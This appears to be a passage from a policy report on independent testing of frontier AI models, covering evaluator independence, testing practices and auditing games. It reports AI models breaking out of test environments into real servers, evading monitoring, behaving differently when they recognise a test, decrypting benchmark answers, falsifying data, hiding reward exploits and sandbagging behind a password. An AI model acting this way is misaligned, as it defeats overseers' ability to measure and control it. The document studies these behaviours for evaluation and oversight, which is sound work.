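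Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators need expertise and independence, so they can't own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. METR gets free model use from several developers, which makes it less dependent on any one of them, but it could hardly do its present work if they all stopped cooperating.

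### A dispute over talking to the tester

An embedded tester learns a lot from employees, so it matters what employees are allowed to say. In the fall of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. On October 2, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported that some of the material allegedly shared may have gone to an outside AI safety organization.

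A week later, OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It denied that the dismissals had to do with safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further details, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

The researchers disagree. Korbak says he was told only that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate an incident in which its agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Balesni was working with other companies to make sure AI systems can still be monitored, and the three say he removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

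In a joint letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, they warn that the way people at the company talked about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. They also urge OpenAI to keep its promise to let in outside safety monitors.

Checking either account requires knowing what the researchers shared and what the rules said. Someone whose job includes talking to a tester can still break a rule about what to share. But employees who don't know what the rules allow may tell a tester less than they could, and the tester won't know what it has missed.

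METR could still publish criticism of OpenAI afterward. On October 22 it released *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, which reported several ways an AI agent could have avoided the company's monitoring in July.

### When the tests reached real systems

In 2026, companies and the UK institute disclosed several cybersecurity tests in which AI models got into or affected real outside systems, and the causes differed between tests.

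Four incidents involved Claude models in tests built by a single outside partner. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company found them:

1. It searched about 141,000 records of tests in which it thought a model might have had internet access. This turned up three incidents.
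2. In August, while collecting records to share with METR, it discovered some that the search had missed. They contained a fourth incident, from January.
3. It then searched about 481 million records of many kinds. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

The last search is reassuring because it found the known cases again without help. But Anthropic used its own model to search for misconduct by its models, and the fourth incident came to light only because an outsider was about to see the records.

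The internet access in the UK institute's test of Mythos 5 was intentional. The institute allowed it in cyber tests at the time but has since stopped. ABC News reported that OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face incident had escaped from a test environment. METR (2026) reported in August that a first scan of its own tests found no evidence that agents had hacked anyone outside.

In its September assessment, Anthropic judged the models' behavior misaligned despite the misconfiguration, because the models had discounted evidence that the systems around them were real. Anthropic had earlier told Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration and not as evidence of misaligned goals, according to a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

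### Should evaluators need a license?

Anthropic and other companies signed a White House accord in 2026 promising to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but that promise does not specify who counts as one.

Anthropic's proposed federal law, which leaked in October, would not require evaluators to have a license. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main AI bill before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Mowshowitz describes the draft as a variation on another bill, the Frontier Act, and says it is stronger in some ways and weaker in others. A California bill introduced in 2025, SB 813, proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI models.

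Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. The comparison is a stronger argument for giving evaluators official status than his company's draft is, because a bank can't choose or dismiss its supervisors.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies rarely make claims precise enough for an auditor to confirm or refute. An official license could therefore make an evaluator's opinion look more certain than it is. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, similarly said access is not enough without expertise and repeatable tests.

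Cotra's objection applies to certifying that an evaluator's methods work. A license could already set rules about money, shares and personal ties, and require evaluators to disclose what a company made them remove.

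## Which practices from these programs fit frontier safety evaluation?

Teams in the DARPA and IARPA programs wanted high scores, but a company that submits an AI model to a test of dangerous abilities may be better off with a low one. GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which means it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model with such abilities needs safeguards even inside the company, and OpenAI paused any work that did not yet have them.

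Hidden test data protects against scores that are too high, but not against scores that are too low. Frontier developers also control access to their models, some test material is too dangerous to publish, and new models can make a test too easy within months. Six practices from the government programs could still help, but all of them need changes.

### Hidden tests held by an outsider

NIST's face recognition tests are the best precedent, because NIST holds the images and runs the companies' software itself. An outsider who tests a closed AI model usually has to send the questions to the developer's own servers. The developer may promise not to keep them, but the tester can't check. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) gives this as a reason why OpenAI's o3 was tested on the "semi-private" version of the ARC-AGI puzzles and not the fully hidden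 one.

Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe a way for both sides to keep their secrets. It uses a secure enclave, a computer that encrypts its own memory so that even the company renting it out can't read the contents:

1. The developer or the tester rents the enclave and loads the software that will run the test.
2. The chip produces a signed fingerprint of that software, and both sides check it.
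3. The developer uploads the model, and the tester uploads the questions. Each side reviews the other's code. It may black out parts of its own, but those parts can only call functions from an approved list that cannot send data out.
4. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test and releases the result.

In the pilot, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite answered safety questions that no model had ever processed. The industry consortium MLCommons supplied the questions, and staff of the nonprofit AVERI judged the answers.

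The pilot still required a lot of trust in Google, which made the model, ran the cloud service, and signed and verified the fingerprint. AVERI also had to accept some Google code that nobody outside the company could inspect. Using an enclave at a rival cloud company would remove part of this problem. Trask and colleagues report that legal agreements and code review now delay such tests more than computing does. Most of these researchers work for Google or for OpenMined, which makes the enclave's software. The largest models would need many linked enclaves, which the team has not yet tried.

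### Models that recognize a test

A question stops being secret once the model reads it. The model may then detect signs of a test, such as an obviously made-up company or codebase.

Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that frontier models could tell records of tests from records of ordinary use better than chance. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a later comparison by the UK AI Security Institute. When the institute asked the models after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 had a detection rate of 12.5% and its successor, Opus 4.6, had 45.5%. But the rate at which the models mentioned being tested without being asked fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Counting only those unprompted remarks would have made the newer model seem less aware of tests.

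Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported in June that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American models within months.

Models can behave differently when they recognize that they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempted it to cheat. Adding one line to tell the model that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior cut its cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result tentative because it comes from a couple of days' work.

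In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026), who work at OpenAI, found that telling an agent only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured changed its success rate substantially, and naming the wrong purpose moved the rate in the opposite direction. These results may be compatible with peralice's, because the line peralice added also hinted at the purpose. Hsu and Arnesen also found that all six models they studied did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use. Recognizing an evaluation can therefore make a model look worse as well as better, so testers can't correct for it by lowering every score.

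In Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model's awareness of a test seemed to shape a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the model's behavior changed, or in which direction.

A model's internal activity doesn't yet reliably show whether the model believes it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers could use this activity to separate test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models studied, with a ROC-AUC above 0.7. But a prompt's origin doesn't show whether the model recognized it as a test. Donnelly and colleagues therefore trained a model to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it believed it was in a test, and to stop mentioning tests in its reasoning. They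 tried three families of detection methods on the model's internal activity, and none could reliably predict when the symbol would appear.

Testers can also try to make tests look real. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave an AI auditor real instructions, tools and code for building its scenarios. Another model then compared each test with a record of real use and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the test 4.6% of the time when the auditor lacked these resources and 32.8% when it had them, where 50% would mean that the model couldn't tell the two apart. The best version reached only 19.3% in a scenario where the model being tested could prevent its own shutdown, a situation that real code can't disguise because it hardly ever occurs outside tests.

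OpenAI took its employees' real tasks and had Astra redo the last step, which reached 42.6% on a similar measure. An outside tester that wants equally realistic tests needs the developer's records, which makes it more dependent on the company it is testing.

Secrecy can also fail when a model searches for the answers. BrowseComp tests whether models can find obscure information online. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model identified the test and decrypted the answers.

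### The case against secret tests

Outsiders can't find the mistakes in a test they can't see. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) warns that private benchmarks give the organization that runs them sole control over access, updates and scoring. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) raises similar worries about private evaluators. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) adds that outsiders can't tell why a score changed, and that developers can still test many versions privately and announce only the best.

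DARPA's intrusion detection data is good evidence for this objection. Mahoney and Chan found the telltale packet values because they could download the files. If Lincoln Laboratory had kept the data secret, detectors might have kept scoring well for the wrong reason without anyone noticing.

A tester can publish a hidden test later, as NIST did with some of TrojAI's hidden models, or publish part of it at once. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) gives the example of FACTS Grounding, a benchmark that releases half of its test set. Outsiders can examine the released half, and a model that does much better on it than on the hidden half has probably trained on it.

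Delayed release suits cybersecurity tasks, because most software flaws become less dangerous once users have installed the fix. Tasks about making a biological weapon may be just as dangerous in ten years, so the tester can instead let a few outside experts with security clearance examine them and publish their opinion. Outside review is weaker than delayed release because readers have to trust the experts, but it is much better than having the test team vouch for itself.

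### A fixed way to submit a model

NIST's face tests and TrojAI required every team to deliver software in the same form. For a frontier model, the rules would have to specify the exact version, whether its safeguards are on, how much computing it may use, and whether testers may read its reasoning or train it further.

Without such rules, even models from the same developer can be hard to compare. Apollo Research had to compare Astra with GPT-5.5 instead of the newer GPT-5.6 Sol because it had no access to Sol's reasoning.

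Tests under fixed conditions can also miss a dangerous ability, as Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores suggest. A tester could therefore run every model once under the standard conditions and once with whatever setup works best. Decisions about safeguards should use the higher score.

A developer could defeat the arrangement by submitting one version for testing and selling another. An enclave's fingerprint could help record which version was tested, but somebody would still have to check that customers get that version.

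### Replacing tests before they wear out

The SAFE contests and NIST's face tests show that an outsider can keep adding hidden test material. Frontier testers would have to add it much faster. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model turns known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the material before, so it built a new version from 20 newer flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. It has also retired two older tests of whether hidden instructions can hijack a model, because recent models nearly always pass them.

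OpenAI decided for itself when to replace these tests. A developer with that freedom could also drop a test because its results were embarrassing, so an outside tester should set the replacement dates in advance.

New tests make it harder to follow progress. Suppose model A solved 80% of the old tasks and model B solves 65% of the new ones. B looks weaker, but if A solves only 50% of the new tasks, B is the stronger model. The tester has to run at least one older model on both sets, so developers must keep old versions available.

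Renewal is most likely to stop when the money does, as it did in TrojAI.

### Rehearsals that don't count

The AI Cyber Challenge held three rehearsals, and several systems still broke down in the final. Frontier testers often get much less time to fix problems. Apollo had three days with Astra, so a day of connection trouble would have taken up a third of its testing time. OpenAI itself had to correct Astra's published results on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, because of a setup mistake.

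A rehearsal could use an older model and retired tasks. Trask and colleagues let the developer supply a mock version of its model, so the tester can write and test the code before the real model arrives. The rehearsal should also check that the test network is actually closed, which it was not in several of Anthropic's 2026 incidents.

A developer might use a rehearsal to learn what the real test looks like and train for it. Using retired tasks in the rehearsal limits that risk, because the developer can study them anyway.

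### Grading the study as well as the result

In DARPA's explainable AI program, the evaluator graded the design of each team's study. Grading study design would also help readers of safety reports, who often see a low rate of misbehavior without knowing how hard anyone looked for it.

In Apollo's test of Astra, the model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one simulated research task. In its reasoning, Astra mentioned being in a test in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at the highest setting. Given those rates and the short testing period, Apollo said the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence either way. OpenAI writes that results affected in this way can be treated like results from a test the model saw in training.

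A grade could cover the testers' time and access, how hard they tried to bring out the ability, and how often the model seemed to recognize the test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) had a referee grade evidence this way. To win, the investigators needed the right answer and at least 4 points out of 7 for how clearly their evidence supported each accusation, so a lucky guess was not enough.

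The grader needs to see what the developer removed from the public report, or the grade will cover only the part the developer was willing to show. Somebody also has to require the grade, or it may fall out of use, as the explainable AI program's checklist did.

### Planting faults to test the testers

If testers find nothing wrong with a model, either it has no serious fault or they missed one. TrojAI and the AI Cyber Challenge planted faults so they could count the misses. An auditing game uses planted faults to test the people and tools that examine language models.

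In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, and four human teams investigated it. The model exploited flaws in its reward model, the software that scores answers during training, and concealed that it was doing so. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, report that methods from the game informed Anthropic's later audits of its products. They also built a copy that anyone can download:

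1. They trained an open model on documents describing 52 quirks of the reward model, such as a liking for answers that recommend movies.
2. They trained it to prefer answers that exploited the quirks. It also exploited five quirks that they had left out of this stage, so it had apparently learned the general aim.
3. They trained it to keep the secret. After that it almost never confessed, even to an AI questioner that already knew the answer.

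A human team can play a game like this only once, because afterward it knows the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, AI agents played it many times. A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions, and pooling many agents' findings raised this to 42%. The researchers had developed the agents on the same game, so both figures may be too high.

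*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes 56 models built with 14 kinds of hidden behavior, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. An AI investigator that could only chat with the models identified the behavior 35.5% of the time, and the best additional tool raised that to 58.0%. The result depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behavior. The same tool succeeded up to 86.6% of the time with models trained on documents about the behavior but helped much less with models trained on examples of it.

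Taylor and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, the nonprofit FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested whether investigators could detect sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do. A red team prepared five models, some of which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The others were harmless but had odd habits meant to mislead the investigators, such as using double negatives. With 160 person-hours, the investigators judged only one model correctly. When they were also allowed to train the models, they got two right, still fewer than guessing would produce on average.

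One useful technique from the experiment was training a model on a single correct answer to a test question, which restored the full ability of every model that was hiding it. This sometimes improved models that weren't hiding anything too, so it is better for measuring a dangerous ability than for proving that a model was hiding one. An outside tester can use it only if the developer allows further training.

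Anthropic got a better result with an easier problem. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work but not to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless ones. A human auditor, helped by an AI agent, correctly identified all five within two hours, which random guessing would do once in 32 tries. The AI agent's own report and scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs, because the evidence against the other two got lost among about 2,100 transcripts.

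Auditors can thus catch a model that misbehaves openly, but one that hides its abilities may well evade them. Planted faults may also differ from those that arise in ordinary training, so auditors' success in these games is weaker evidence of safety than their failure is of danger. A developer may refuse to make a sabotaging copy of its best model for outsiders, who would then have to practice on open models, which are usually weaker.

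### A three-year program for one risk

This design is an illustration, and all its figures are invented. The program, Padlock, measures whether frontier models can break into well-protected software without human help. CAISI, the testing center at NIST, hosts it from the first day, so the program needs no handover at the end. The Department of Homeland Security, which has to protect government networks and already supports NIST's face recognition tests, agrees beforehand to pay for two more years.

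| Work | Who does it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and replacing tasks | A university laboratory | $6 million |
| Running the tests and maintaining the harness | CAISI | $6 million |
| Computing | CAISI, through a cloud company that develops no frontier models | $4.5 million |
| Planting faults | A red team with no other role | $3 million |
| Reviewing hidden tasks and grading the studies | Five outside experts with security clearance | $1.5 million |
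| Continuing for two years at a smaller scale | CAISI, paid by Homeland Security | $9 million |

The first three years cost $21 million, or $7 million a year. By comparison, METR sought about $5 million for each area of its work in 2026. Developers supply their models but do not pay the testers.

Every six months the laboratory writes 100 tasks based on newly disclosed flaws. It publishes 20 for practice, uses 50 as the hidden test and keeps 30 as a holdout set, which CAISI uses once a year. A model that takes both rounds in a year is tested on 100 hidden tasks and 60 holdout tasks. If it solves about half of them, its scores on the two sets can differ by up to 16 percentage points through luck alone, so the holdout set can detect only fairly serious tuning.

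Each set of tasks is retired after a year, or sooner if a model solves 90% of it. The laboratory publishes a retired task once the software's users have had 90 days to install the patch, but it never publishes the working attacks.

Before each round, CAISI rehearses with an older model and retired tasks. Once a year the red team gives CAISI ten altered open models, some of which hide their hacking ability. If CAISI misses any of these, it has to state the miss rate beside every low score in its next report.

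CAISI publishes all scores within 60 days, and no developer can block one. A developer can ask CAISI to remove trade secrets or details that would help attackers, but the outside experts decide, and the report lists what they removed.

Padlock's weakest point is that a developer can refuse to take part. CAISI could publish the refusal, but a company that expects a bad result might prefer a published refusal. Federal agencies could agree to buy only tested models. That would give developers a reason to join and would bring the test to the top level of survival. Otherwise the program would need a law like the EU's AI Act.

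Padlock combines parts of several published proposals. Like the sealed exam that *LLM Olympiad* proposes, it keeps the questions secret until the test, but it can also withhold them for up to a year afterward, so outsiders have to wait longer to check them. It could use the enclave from *Double Blind Evals* for companies that won't let anyone else run their models. *Double Blind Evals* explains how to run a test but not who would pay for new questions each year.

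*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) supports a safe harbor for independent researchers who test AI models in the public interest, similar to the rules that protect people who look for security flaws. More than 350 researchers and advocates had asked for one in an open letter in March 2024. Thousands of outsiders could find problems that Padlock's small team would never think to test for. But a safe harbor alone would not let them test unreleased models, train models further or turn off safeguards, and measuring dangerous abilities often requires such access.
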